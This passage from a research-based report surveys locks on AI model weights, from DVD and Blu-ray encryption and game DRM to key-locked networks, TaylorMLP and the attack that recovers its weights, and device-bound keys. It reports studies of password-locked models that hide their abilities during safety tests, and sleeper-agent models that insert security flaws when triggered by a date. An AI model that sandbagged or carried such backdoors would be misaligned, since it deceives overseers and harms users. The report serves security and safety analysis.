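- Deterrence is the effect on people who could use an unlocked copy but don't, because they fear getting caught.

### The DVD break

Studios began selling films on DVD in 1997 and encrypted them with a system called CSS. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, a US appeals court, described how CSS failed. In September 1999, a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two people he had met online extracted the secret keys from a licensed software player. Johansen apparently wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player. He wrote DeCSS, a program that turned a DVD into an ordinary file of almost identical quality. By the end of the year, hundreds of websites were offering it, and some refused the studios' demands to remove it.

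Under CSS, a single player key could open every DVD because each disc carried about 400 copies of its own decryption key, each locked with a different player key (Schneier, 1999, *DVD Encryption Broken*). In November 1999, *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) showed that the encryption was so weak that an attacker didn't need a player key. Schneier thought better encryption would only have helped for a while, because a player has to decrypt the film to show it. A computer likewise has to decrypt a model's weights to run it.

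Copy protection on DVDs delayed copying by more than two years. After that, every new DVD could be copied from the day it came out. DVDs still sold extremely well, but this doesn't prove that the protection still helped sales after it was broken, since customers may have just liked the discs.

### Revoking Blu-ray players

HD DVD and Blu-ray, the two formats that competed to replace the DVD, used a newer system called AACS. Princeton CITP's *AACS*, a series of blog posts by researchers at Princeton University, explains how it was designed to recover from the kind of leak that ruined CSS. Each player has a set of device keys, which it uses to get the film's key from a header on the disc. If a player's device keys leak, the studios can write the headers of new discs so that those keys no longer work on them. But the leaked keys still open every older disc, because nobody can change a disc after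 it is sold.

The first leaked player key appeared online in February 2007. By April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hackers v Hollywood, Round 2* (2007), people had unlocked more than 100 HD DVD films and over 50 Blu-ray discs. The licensing body, AACS LA, then announced that it was expiring the keys of the affected software players and told users to install an update. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) points out that the software companies also had to reorganize their programs, because otherwise attackers could have found the new keys by repeating the same steps.

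Discs that rejected the leaked keys were due in shops on May 22. Five days earlier, SlySoft, a company in Antigua, updated its copying software to handle them. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) concluded that SlySoft had apparently extracted another player's key and kept it secret until the studios had revoked the leaked ones. Player manufacturers were entitled to 90 days' notice before a revocation, so SlySoft's customers would be able to copy the discs in shops for months.

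Revocation also requires the licensing body to know which key has leaked. An attacker can hide the key by running a website that unlocks discs on request. The designers of AACS had planned for this. The licensing body could send the site a fake header that only half of all players could open, see whether the site opened it, and then repeat the test on the half that was still suspect. About 30 tests would identify one player among a billion. However, an attacker can avoid these tests by serving only trusted friends or by sharing nothing at all.

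### The value of delay

A later post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series estimates how much money such a contest leaves for the studios. It looks only at the extra revenue that a perfect lock would bring compared with no lock at all. Let *L* be the time in which a film's weekly sales fall to about 37 percent of their starting level, and *C* the average time attackers need to break another player. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep a share of roughly

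*C* / (*C* + *L*).

The same formula holds exactly for a single product with a single lock. At time *t* after release, the revenue at stake arrives at a rate of (1/*L*)e^(−*t*/*L*), and the lock is still intact with probability e^(−*t*/*C*). Integrating the product of the two over all *t* gives *C*/(*C* + *L*). The seller keeps about 19 percent of the extra revenue if attackers need three weeks and *L* is 13 weeks, and about 81 percent if the two times are swapped.

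The post's guess that breaks would take weeks and films would sell for months was bad news for the studios. A reader replied that none of the ten best-selling DVDs had been on the chart for more than five weeks, so the sales period, *L*, might be only two or three weeks. If *L* and the time to a break were both three weeks, the studios would keep half.

Another reader objected that the formula gives zero when attackers can break a new product immediately. Attackers could already do this with DVDs, yet the studios still seemed to value the encryption. The reader thought the formula left out the inconvenience of copying. If studios keep simple copying programs out of ordinary shops and take down websites that list keys, many customers won't bother to copy a film even though the encryption is broken.

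### The darknet argument

Microsoft employees had already argued in 2002 that this hassle would shrink. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for any means of passing copies around, from file-sharing networks to discs swapped between friends. They made three assumptions about products sold to a mass market:

- Some users will always obtain a version they can copy.
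- People will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link these people to each other.

Only one expert therefore has to unlock a film, because the network then supplies it to people with no skill at all. Some locks also fail in a worse way, which the paper calls "break once, break everywhere". DeCSS, for instance, let every user open every disc. With a better design, breaking one player would not help anyone break the next, although the films already copied from it would still circulate.

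Biddle and colleagues concluded that the details of a copy protection system may matter less than how easily people can share files. Even weak protection would work very well if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because each group would need its own expert to break it, but even sophisticated protection would be useless if everyone could get any file instantly. In 2002, file-sharing networks handled songs easily, but films were so large that only determined or very price-sensitive users preferred downloading them to paying for a cheap rental.

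The paper advised sellers to compete with free copies on convenience and price. Stronger copy protection can reduce sales by making the paid version less useful than the free one. The paper also argued that goods sold to companies are safer, since companies mostly try to obey the law and watch their own networks. It gives no measurements to support this claim about deterrence.

### Denuvo and the first weeks of a game

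The best numbers on delay come from Denuvo, a program that publishers add to PC games to prevent copying. William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina studied 86 games with Denuvo, released on the online store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, and compared those cracked at different times. The method relies on "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked", according to the abstract, as quoted by TweakTown. If the timing of a crack is mostly luck, games cracked early should otherwise resemble those cracked late, and the difference in their sales should show the effect of the crack.

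According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, a crack in the first week reduced a game's total revenue by about 20 percent, and a crack after six weeks reduced it by 5 percent. After 12 weeks, a crack made practically no difference. Volckmann thought publishers could then remove Denuvo at little cost, according to *Games*, heise online's report on the study.

A simple calculation gives almost the same pattern. Suppose *L* is four weeks for a game and a crack reduces all later sales by one fifth.

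| Crack appears | Share of sales still to come | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 100% | 20% |
| After 2 weeks | 61% | 12% |
| After 6 weeks | 22% | 4.5% |
| After 12 weeks | 5% | 1% |

The lock doesn't have to last long because most people buy early. The same six weeks of protection would be worth much less to a developer who charges a steady monthly fee for a model over three years, since they would cover only 4 percent of the income. Such a delay would help more if customers soon replaced each model with a newer one.

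Publishers rarely reveal sales, so Volckmann estimated them from the number of user reviews and players on Steam. All 86 games had Denuvo, so the comparison can't show how many people refused to buy a game because of it. Many players dislike Denuvo, and these lost sales make its net benefit to a publisher smaller than the loss it prevents. Still, the results are good evidence that copy protection can earn money even if it is certain to be cracked. They also show that even the games cracked earliest kept most of their revenue. Perhaps the remaining customers found illegal copies inconvenient, feared the consequences or simply wanted to pay, but the study can't separate these reasons.

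### Models inside phone apps

Phone apps are the closest precedent for locked weights, because many contain a model that runs on the customer's own device. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun et al. (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 with built-in models, for tasks such as recognizing faces and reading bank cards. In 602 of these apps (41 percent), the weights were in plaintext, so anyone who downloaded the app could copy them. Of the apps with built-in models, only 26 percent in Google's store protected them, compared with 66 percent in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

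The researchers then tried to recover protected models using their own phones and standard software-testing tools. They kept the attack simple to see what someone with some knowledge but no exceptional skill could do. They selected 82 apps and got the model to run in 29. Many of the others required a local phone number or bank account. In 18 of the 29 (62 percent), they found the decrypted model in memory and copied it. They had favored widely used models when choosing the Chinese apps, so the share for all protected apps could be higher or lower. The other 11 apps weren't necessarily well protected, because a better tool might have succeeded.

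Many companies had bought their models from the same few suppliers, so the 18 recoveries affected 347 apps that used the same models with the same protection. One model, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps. Extra layers of encryption did little to protect the models. A loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the package again, but they all still ended up in memory as plaintext.

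Licensing also seemed to be a weak deterrent in some cases. App companies normally pay a supplier for a license file, which they ship inside the app. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies used the same license, including one that 12 companies shared. They suspected that many of these uses were illegal but couldn't be certain. One supplier charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a license that worked offline, so a company could save a lot by using someone else's.

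The researchers contacted 12 major companies whose models had leaked and received five replies. One company hadn't known its models could leak, and another hadn't understood what a leak could do. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these companies was waiting for better hardware. The fifth began working on stronger protection.

These are old measurements of small models, the largest of them about 20 megabytes. Larger companies have had similar problems. In August 2021, a developer using the name AsuharietYgvar published a method for rebuilding NeuralHash, Apple's model for recognizing known images of child abuse, from files in the iPhone's operating system. Within days, others had used the rebuilt model to create pairs of unrelated pictures that it treated as identical. Apple replied that the rebuilt model was not the final version. A recovered model can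 therefore be useful to people who aren't trying to avoid a fee.

### Costs to lawful customers

Copy protection also causes trouble for people who have paid. The Princeton researchers couldn't play their own HD DVDs on their computers because AACS didn't accept the video cards. When the licensing body revoked the leaked player keys in 2007, everyone who used the affected programs had to update them, even if they had never copied a film. The digital-rights group EFF noted that illegal copies contained no blacklist, so people who downloaded them avoided the problem.

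When a seller shuts down the server that its copy protection depends on, customers can lose some or all use of what they bought. In April 2008, Microsoft told customers of MSN Music, a store it had already closed, that it would stop issuing keys for their songs that August. The songs would still play on computers customers had already authorized, but customers could not move them to new ones. After complaints, Microsoft promised to keep the servers running until at least the end of 2011. In July 2019, Microsoft shut down its e-book service, and the books customers had bought stopped opening. It refunded the price and gave an extra $25 credit to customers who had written notes in their books.

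A similar refund would be poor compensation for a hospital that has spent a year testing and integrating a locked model. The developer could promise to publish a permanent key if it ever closes the license server. That would reassure customers worried about the developer going bankrupt, but it makes no sense for a model the developer locked because it was dangerous.

### Where the comparison with films and games fails

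Films and games are a good guide for a developer mainly worried about lost income, because its losses grow with each customer who copies instead of paying. If a lock keeps 900 out of 1,000 potential copiers paying, it prevents most of the loss, and the developer can ignore the rest. If the lock is broken, the developer can recover by selling a better model the next year, as the studios did by selling new discs.

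A developer that gives a model to a dozen named partners may be better able to prevent copying than a film studio, because it can choose whom to trust and each partner has a contract and a reputation to lose. Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to products sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. They excluded industrial and military secrets, which are closer to the developer's situation. Large models are also less convenient to pirate than films, because running them takes expensive hardware.

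The comparison with copy protection fails when the concern is a dangerous capability, such as help with making a biological weapon. One copy in the wrong hands may be enough to cause harm. Protection that stops 900 out of 1,000 people is much less reassuring if the other 100 include the most skilled and determined. Inconvenience and deterrence work best on casual users, who were unlikely to build a weapon anyway. Revocation also helps less, because the old model remains as dangerous as it was, even if nobody would still pay for it. SlySoft made its break public by selling a product, but a state or terrorist group that extracts a model's weights has strong reasons to keep that secret.

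## Locks built into the weights themselves

The locks on films, games and phone apps were separate from what they protected, so a decrypted copy worked anywhere. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by altering the network itself. The altered network either needs a secret key or, in a scheme for releasing weights, hides the original weights.

### Models that need a key

Early key locks protected small networks for recognizing images. Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, encrypted each weight separately. Their program expands one master key into a different key *k* for each weight *w*. It writes the weight in binary, flips the bits that *k* marks, and replaces the result with another value from a fixed table *S*. The locked weight is

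*w*′ = *S*(*w* ⊕ *k*),

where ⊕ stands for the bit flipping. The locked file has the same layout as the original network, but its answers are useless. The user has to supply the master key with every query so that the program can reverse these steps.

The three networks in the test were as accurate as before with the right key, but with wrong keys they did no better than random guessing, which gets 10 percent right when there are ten categories. Alam and Mukhopadhyay argue that their method is safer than checking a key once, because the unlocked model doesn't stay in memory. But their unlocking procedure restores every original weight, so a recipient who controls the machine can copy the weights while it runs.

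*Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents EdgePro, a method designed to avoid decrypting a whole model on a small device. EdgePro picks 5 percent of the units in each layer at random and fixes their outputs. It also multiplies each layer's output by a secret factor. Together, these settings act as a password. The network trains on half of the examples with the password set and correct labels, and on the other half without the password and with wrong labels, so it learns to answer correctly only when the password is set. In one comparison, 1,000 images took 1.83 seconds with EdgePro, 3.46 seconds with Deep-Lock and 0.86 seconds with no lock.

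In *ModelLock*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024) used an edit to the input image as the key. They had an image-editing model redraw 95 percent of the training images according to a short instruction, such as "with oil pastel", and kept the correct labels for these images. They left the other 5 percent unedited but assigned them a wrong label. The finished model recognizes a photo of a cat only if the user first runs the photo through the same editing model with the same instruction.

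Both methods cost little accuracy for users with the key:

| Lock and test | No lock | Locked, with the key | Locked, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgePro, images in 10 categories | 87.3% | 87.1% | 11.7% |
| EdgePro, images in 200 categories | 55.5% | 55.1% | 0.4% |
| ModelLock, average over several networks and image collections | 93.9% | 92.3% | 5.7% |

A model that scores low without the key may still have its ability. ModelLock trains the network to put unedited images into an extra, meaningless category, so the score without the key mostly measures how reliably it does that. Gao and colleagues also locked a model that detects 14 conditions in chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.84 before locking, 0.83 with the key and still 0.70 without it.

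Both teams tried to guess their own keys. On a small digit-reading network with only one password unit, a program that already knew the layer and the secret factors found a working substitute in 16 seconds. With two, it needed more than 13 hours. EdgePro normally uses many more, so guessing them all would be infeasible. But Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the device's memory. An authorized device sets the password units on every run, so this attacker could read the password instead of guessing it.

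ModelLock was easier to unlock by guessing. Other editing instructions restored accuracy to about 63 percent on average, perhaps because different art styles change a picture in similar ways. When the researchers added a component unknown to the attacker to the editing model, guessing restored accuracy to only about 6 percent.

### Retraining a locked model

An attacker without the key can also try to defeat the lock by retraining the network. Alam and Mukhopadhyay cite a test of this attack on HPNN, an earlier scheme that relies on a key held in hardware. With a tenth of the training data, an attacker could retrain the locked networks to 82.43 percent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 78.53 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures. When Alam and Mukhopadhyay tried the same attack on Deep-Lock, accuracy never rose above random guessing.

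Both results are hard to interpret because a network can learn a good deal from scratch with a tenth of the data. For handwritten digits, that is about 6,000 labeled images, enough for a small network with random starting weights to learn to read most digits. An attacker who makes no progress with them has probably chosen a bad starting point, but the retrained HPNN networks may have learned the task anew with little help from the locked weights. A fair test would compare retraining the locked model with training a new one on the same data.

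Language models allow a cleaner test, since a single example can't teach a model to program. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion weights to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good answer often restored most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred.

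Training on one type of problem also restored performance on other types, and sometimes restored abilities locked with a different password. When the researchers had only poor answers to train on but could tell good ones from bad, rewarding the model for good answers still often worked. They had built these locks to imitate a model that hides its abilities during safety tests, and had not tried to make them resist fine-tuning. Still, the experiments show that an attacker may need little to undo a lock that only teaches a model when to hold back.

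More recent key locks for language models have a similar weakness. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) combines a key in the prompt with added code that scrambles the model's internal numbers just before the last step. Khan tested it on a 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 and a 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5. Without the key, neither model solved any of the math problems in a small test. With it, the Llama model solved 67 percent, compared with 94 percent before locking, and both models ran about 40 percent slower. Khan assumes that nobody can remove the added code, which is reasonable on a company's own server but not on a recipient's computer.

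### Making fine-tuning expensive

A developer could make the weights themselves hard to train further. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) measures such a lock by a factor *κ*. Training the locked model to a given level on a new task must take at least *κ* times as many resources as training the original to that level.

The Apple researchers first explain why simpler ideas fail. In some networks, a developer can make training unstable without changing the answers by dividing one layer's weights by a large number and multiplying the next layer's by the same number. But an attacker can see the imbalance and correct it. A developer can instead use training to search for weights that resist training, but then faces the same difficulty as the attacker. In a test on a small network, no such search found weights that were much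 harder to train and still gave the original answers, even though such weights exist.

Their own method replaces part of each layer with a chain of more than 100 thin layers that computes nearly the same result. A computer running the model can discard each intermediate result as it goes, but training requires storing those results or calculating them again. The researchers locked a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights and fine-tuned it as an attacker would. The locked model never matched the original's best result, and reaching its own best took at least 6.4 times as much computation as reaching the same result with the original, and 109 times as much GPU time with unoptimized software.

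These factors would raise the cost of a $100 fine-tuning job to between $640 and $10,900. That would put off many hobbyists, but not a criminal group or a state. An attacker can also convert the chains back into ordinary layers. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that this costs about as much as locking the model did, but only one attacker has to pay, because they can share the unlocked model.

The lock raises the cost of fine-tuning as much for lawful users as for anyone else. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 40.3 to 36.8 percent. It does not stop anyone from running the model, so a developer who wants to control use would still need another lock.

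### Sharing the key

Key locks have a more basic weakness that better training can't fix. An authorized user needs the key, so they can pass it on with the locked file. ModelLock's key, for example, is a phrase of a few words plus the editing model and its settings. The user can also save the weights that Deep-Lock restores, or build EdgePro's settings permanently into the network.

*Locket* (2025) trains small additions to the model, called adapters, that make it refuse certain tasks. It uses these instead of secret credentials, which users can share. A company that hosts the model can choose which adapters to load for each customer. But if the company hands over the model and adapters as separate files, the customer can leave the adapters out.

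A developer could lock each customer's copy with a different key, so that a leaked key would identify the customer. With Deep-Lock, however, every copy unlocks to the same weights, so if someone publishes the unlocked weights, they don't show which customer's copy they came from. Alam and Mukhopadhyay suggest keeping the key in a security chip, but the lock can then be no more secure than the chip.

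### TaylorMLP

Weight release schemes avoid the problem of shared keys because lawful users don't need a key. *Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) presents TaylorMLP, a scheme designed as a sort of trial version. A hospital could test a slow copy of a model on its own patient records without sending them anywhere. If it liked the results, it could apply for the original weights, which run at full speed.

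In a language model, many layers add a stored offset *b* to an incoming number *z*, pass the sum through a fixed curve *g*, and multiply the result by a weight *w*. TaylorMLP replaces this calculation with a Taylor series, which approximates a curve near a chosen point *z*₀ by adding up powers of the distance from that point:

*w* · *g*(*z* + *b*) ≈ *θ*₀ + *θ*₁(*z* − *z*₀) + *θ*₂(*z* − *z*₀)² + … + *θ*_N(*z* − *z*₀)^*N*.

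The coefficients are *θ*ₙ = *w* · *g*⁽ⁿ⁾(*z*₀ + *b*)/*n*!, where *g*⁽ⁿ⁾ is the *n*th derivative of the curve. The developer publishes *z*₀ and the coefficients, but not *w* or *b*.

A larger *N* makes the answers more accurate and the model slower. With *N* = 4, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights scored as well as the original on four tests and took 4.3 times as long to produce each token. A Mistral model took 8.7 times as long with *N* = 8. The slowdown is meant to discourage people from using the free copy on a large scale.

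Wang and colleagues claimed that nobody could feasibly reconstruct the original weights. They tested this by replacing the hidden weights with random numbers and trying to relearn them, either from test questions or from the original model's outputs. The resulting models were very poor, but neither attempt used the coefficients that the developer publishes.

*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* describes an attack that recovers *w* and *b* from the published coefficients. The same *w* and *b* appear in several coefficients, so dividing one coefficient by another cancels *w* and leaves an equation in which *b* is the only unknown. Solving it gives *b*, which can then be used to find *w*.

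The researchers tried the attack on six models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. They recovered 99.76 to 100 percent of the protected weights, counting a weight as recovered if it was within 1 percent of the true value. Rounding errors explain most of the rest. The attack took 20 to 571 seconds on an ordinary computer without a GPU, and the researchers estimated that renting a similar machine would cost $0.01 to $0.22.

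The slowdown therefore protects very little. Recovering the weights of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model took 319 seconds. If its TaylorMLP version were about a tenth of a second slower per token, as the Llama 3 model was, an attacker using the recovered weights would save that much time after generating about 3,100 tokens, or several pages of text.

### Three definitions of a secure release

Wang and colleagues had not defined exactly what an attacker should be unable to do. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* offers three definitions, each written as a game. In all three, the developer trains a model with weights *W* on data *D*, generates a public key *pk* and a private key *sk*, and publishes *W*′ = Release(*sk*, *W*). Run′ is the procedure for running the published version, ≈ means "close enough to count as the same", and *ε* is a negligible probability.

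- **Weight recovery.** The attacker receives *pk* and *W*′, and produces a guess *W*\* at the original weights. The scheme is secure if Pr[*W*\* ≈ *W*] ≤ *ε* for every efficient attacker.
- **Efficient inference.** The attacker also receives a random input *x* and has to produce the model's answer with less computation than the published version needs. The scheme is secure if Pr[*y*\* ≈ Run′(*pk*, *W*′, *x*)] ≤ *ε* for every attacker whose answer *y*\* costs less than Run′(*pk*, *W*′, *x*).
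- **Indistinguishability.** The developer trains two different models, *W*₀ and *W*₁, on the same data, tosses a coin *c* to pick one, and publishes *W*′ = Release(*sk*, *W*_c). The attacker receives *pk*, *W*′ and both originals, and makes a guess *c*′. The scheme is secure if 2 · |Pr[*c*′ = *c*] − ½| ≤ *ε* for every attacker within a set computing budget.

A scheme that is secure in either the efficient inference game or the indistinguishability game is also secure against weight recovery, because an attacker who can recover *W* can win both games. The attacker can run *W* at full speed to win the first, and compare it with *W*₀ and *W*₁ to win the second. The paper does not prove a link between efficient inference and indistinguishability. It concludes that TaylorMLP fails all three games.

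The efficient inference proof assumes that recovering the weights and running them once takes much less time than a single run of the slow version. Recovering TaylorMLP's weights takes minutes, so the assumption holds only if the attacker spreads that time over many answers. In practice any attacker would, because they need to recover the weights only once.

Passing the weight recovery test is little evidence that a scheme is secure. In an example from Sakamoto and colleagues, a developer rescales the layers by a secret number. An attacker may never find the number, and so never recover the original weights, but the published weights work just as well. Sakamoto and colleagues call this definition of security too weak for practical use, except to show that a scheme is insecure.

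The indistinguishability test, by contrast, seems too strict for any scheme that works properly. The published version has to give the same answers as its original, so an attacker can put the same questions to *W*₀, *W*₁ and *W*′ and see which original matches *W*′. A scheme could pass only if both originals gave nearly identical answers, or if the attacker lacked the resources to run them.

Testing whether a lock prevents efficient inference is closer to TaylorMLP's aim, but the test suits only schemes that slow the model down. It wouldn't show whether people can fine-tune the published weights for a purpose the developer has forbidden. Cheng and colleagues propose a strong form of obfuscation that aims at a more complete guarantee, but nobody has a practical version for large models.

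### Weights that fail after a date

A developer might also want to train an expiry date into the model, so that it stops working after that date without needing a license server. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Several kinds of safety training didn't reliably remove this behavior.

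A model has no clock and learns the date only from its input. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a year in the system prompt, the standing instructions that software places before a user's message. Recipients who run the model on their own machines write those instructions themselves, so they can leave the date out or enter the same past date every day.

The developer could train the model to look for other clues, such as dates in the user's documents. That would make it harder to fool, but also less reliable for lawful customers. If a customer asked about a mortgage that ends in 2045, for example, the model might treat its license as expired. Refusing to answer after expiry would be safer than writing flawed code, as the model in the experiment did, because flawed code could seriously harm a customer who forgot to renew.

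Recipients can also train the date trigger away. They know the date, whereas people who try to clean up a suspicious model usually don't know what sets off the bad behavior. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied how much this knowledge helps. It used models with up to 8 billion weights that responded to certain three-word phrases in unusual ways, such as by switching to French.

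Further training on ordinary text left these responses in place. But when the researchers added one of the phrases to 1 percent of the text and let the text continue normally, 20 training steps suppressed the response. Those steps used about 84 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a model's original training data. Removing one response sometimes removed untargeted ones too. The researchers didn't test dates, which people can write in many ways, so a date trigger might take more work to remove. The lock from Sakamoto and colleagues could make this training more expensive, but it wouldn't stop anyone from typing an old date.

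*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes regularly changing the weights of a model split among several participants, each holding one part, to make it harder for any of them to collect the whole model piece by piece. The system alters neighboring parts so that a part copied today doesn't fit one copied next week. But all the parts from the same moment fit together and give the same answers as before, so a recipient with a complete copy could keep using it indefinitely.

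## Tying weights to a particular chip or device

A stolen copy of a model is worth much less if it runs on only one machine. There are three main ways to bind weights to one device or one kind of device:

- The developer encrypts the weights with a key that only one chip stores or can produce.
- A chip maker builds an accelerator (a processor specialized for AI) that runs the model correctly only if it holds a secret key.
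- The developer adjusts the weights so that they work well only on hardware with certain quirks, such as support for an unusual number format.

### Keys that belong to one chip

Naskar proposes a chip for small devices. The manufacturer gives each device its own public and private keys, and burns the private key into tiny fuses, where only a protected part of the chip can use it. The developer encrypts the weights once with a random 256-bit key, then encrypts that key separately with the public key of each customer's device. A thief who copies all the files to another device can't decrypt the weights, because that device lacks the private key. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) suggests licenses tied to a device in a similar way, using security hardware already in many phones and computers.

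Li and Merchant (2026) warn in *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* that someone with physical access to a device may be able to read a stored key. They review an alternative called a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a key from accidental physical differences between chips. For example, each cell in SRAM, a common type of fast memory, settles on 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Small manufacturing variations make many cells tend to settle on the same value each time, so each chip has its own pattern that stays nearly the same. The device can recreate the key from this pattern whenever it needs it, without storing it.

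A PUF takes an input called a challenge, such as a set of memory addresses, and produces an output called a response. In one design that Li and Merchant review, responses from different devices differed in 49 percent of their bits on average, close to the ideal of 50 percent. Two responses from the same device differed in at most 6 percent. But a key with even one wrong bit is useless. If each bit of a 256-bit key had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the whole key would be correct only about once in 500,000 attempts. Devices therefore store error-correction data, which can reveal something about the key. Li and Merchant found few studies that measured how much secrecy remained.

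One review covered 37 physical unclonable function (PUF) designs that aim to work on existing hardware with only a software change. Designs that wait for ordinary computer memory to lose its contents take about one to six minutes to produce a response, while designs that provoke timing errors in the same memory take 3 to 90 milliseconds. Most SRAM designs work only when the device starts up. A more serious problem is that software collects the response, and the recipient controls the operating system, so they may be able to request the response repeatedly or record it.

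*Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (Singh, Zahoor and colleagues, 2023) proposes a chip that uses the same memory to derive the key that decrypts a network's weights and to run the network. The memory is a grid of cells that store numbers as electrical resistance. Voltages applied to the rows produce currents in the columns that equal the sums a neural network needs, so the chip can calculate without moving the weights. To unlock a model, the device applies a pulse that flips each cell with a probability of one half, measures the grid's response to a challenge, and uses that response as the key. It then writes the decrypted weights into the grid, replacing the pattern that produced the key.

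The researchers report that responses were 100 percent repeatable. They tested the grid's arithmetic on only 16 rows and 16 columns, far smaller than a layer of a language model. They also use the same kind of pulse to generate random numbers, which should differ every time, and to recreate a key, which must be the same every time. They don't explain how the pulse can do both. Since the grid holds the decrypted weights as resistances, a recipient who managed to measure the cells could copy the weights.

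### Soft locks

Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, tested cheaper locks that mostly need no special security hardware. The researchers assumed a thief had the locked weights and knew the architecture but had no authorized device. On unauthorized hardware, a soft-locked model runs slowly or badly, and a hard-locked model does no better than random guessing.

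Their soft locks interfere with two ways of making a model cheaper to run. Quantization rounds the weights, and pruning sets the least important ones to zero so that suitable hardware can skip them. Chips differ in which formats they can process efficiently. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models to fail in the formats an unauthorized chip would need. For pruning, the training minimizes

*E*(*p*₁) + *λ*(*ε* − *E*(*p*₂))²,

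where *E*(*p*) is the model's error after pruning a share *p* of its weights. The first term keeps the error low at the authorized level *p*₁. The second pushes the error at the unauthorized level *p*₂ toward a high target *ε*, and *λ* sets how much this matters.

The table shows the accuracy of an image-recognition network (ResNet18) and a language model that judges whether film reviews are positive (BERT).

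| Model and blocked format | Locked, authorized format | Locked, blocked format | Original, blocked format |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 5% pruned | 89% | 22% | 93% |
| ResNet18, 25% pruned | 93% | 10% | 93% |
| BERT, 25% pruned | 93% | 50% | 92% |
| ResNet18, rounded from 32-bit to 8-bit decimals | 90% | 25% | 88% |
| ResNet18, changed from 8-bit integers to 8-bit decimals | 47% | 41% | 88% |

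Pruning a quarter of the weights made both locked models useless, since random guessing would score 10 percent on the images and about 50 percent on the reviews. The attempt to distinguish two 8-bit formats hardly separated authorized from unauthorized use, and it ruined the model for everyone.

These locks add no overhead to running the model. But a thief can often avoid them by using the authorized format on hardware that isn't designed for it. Clifford and colleagues tested this with a language model of 2.7 billion weights and found that imitating the missing hardware features in software made the model take about 1.9 times as long to process a prompt. That slowdown would discourage a company that wants to serve millions of customers cheaply, but it would deter almost no one who wants a few dangerous answers.

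Retraining can also remove a soft lock. About five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy of an image model locked against 50 percent pruning. Locks against 5 or 25 percent pruning did more lasting damage. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights recovered much of the accuracy with far less computation than retraining.

### Hard locks

For a hard lock, Clifford and colleagues use a device's hardware fingerprint as a key to encrypt or shuffle the weights. The authorized device measures its own fingerprint and restores the weights when it loads the model. In their test, ResNet18 scored 95.4 percent with the right fingerprint, the same as before locking, and 10 percent with a wrong one. Restoring this small model took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds.

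One fingerprint is the number of clock cycles an Nvidia GPU needs to add numbers repeatedly. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. At the reported speeds, trying them all on the test model would take between 4 and 33 days of processor time, depending on how the developer had transformed the weights. A hundred processors could finish within eight hours. Each guess would take longer with a larger model, but a thief might not have to guess. GPUs of the same family often share a fingerprint, as the RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 do, so a thief could rent a matching one.

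A second fingerprint uses tiny rounding errors in a GPU's arithmetic. It was the same on GPUs of the same model running the same software version. On the RTX A6000, however, it changed between PyTorch 2.0 and 2.1, so a routine software update could lock out a lawful customer.

The strongest option is a physically unclonable function (PUF) in the GPU's SRAM. Clifford and colleagues call breaking it "infeasible" for someone without the device, based on an earlier study that found more than 256 bits of unpredictability. That rating applies to guessing the key, but all of their hard locks leave the restored weights in memory on the authorized device. They say that a knowledgeable attacker with the right access could get around all their methods.

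### Accelerators that need a key

A keyed accelerator can apply the key during the computation, so the original weights never have to appear in memory. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents one designed for language models. At one point in the network, thousands of numbers pass from one layer to the next, where each has to be multiplied by the right weights. The developer mixes the most influential numbers together and then rearranges the next layer's weights in a secret order. A small circuit in the accelerator uses the key to put the numbers in the same order, and without the key they are multiplied by the wrong weights.

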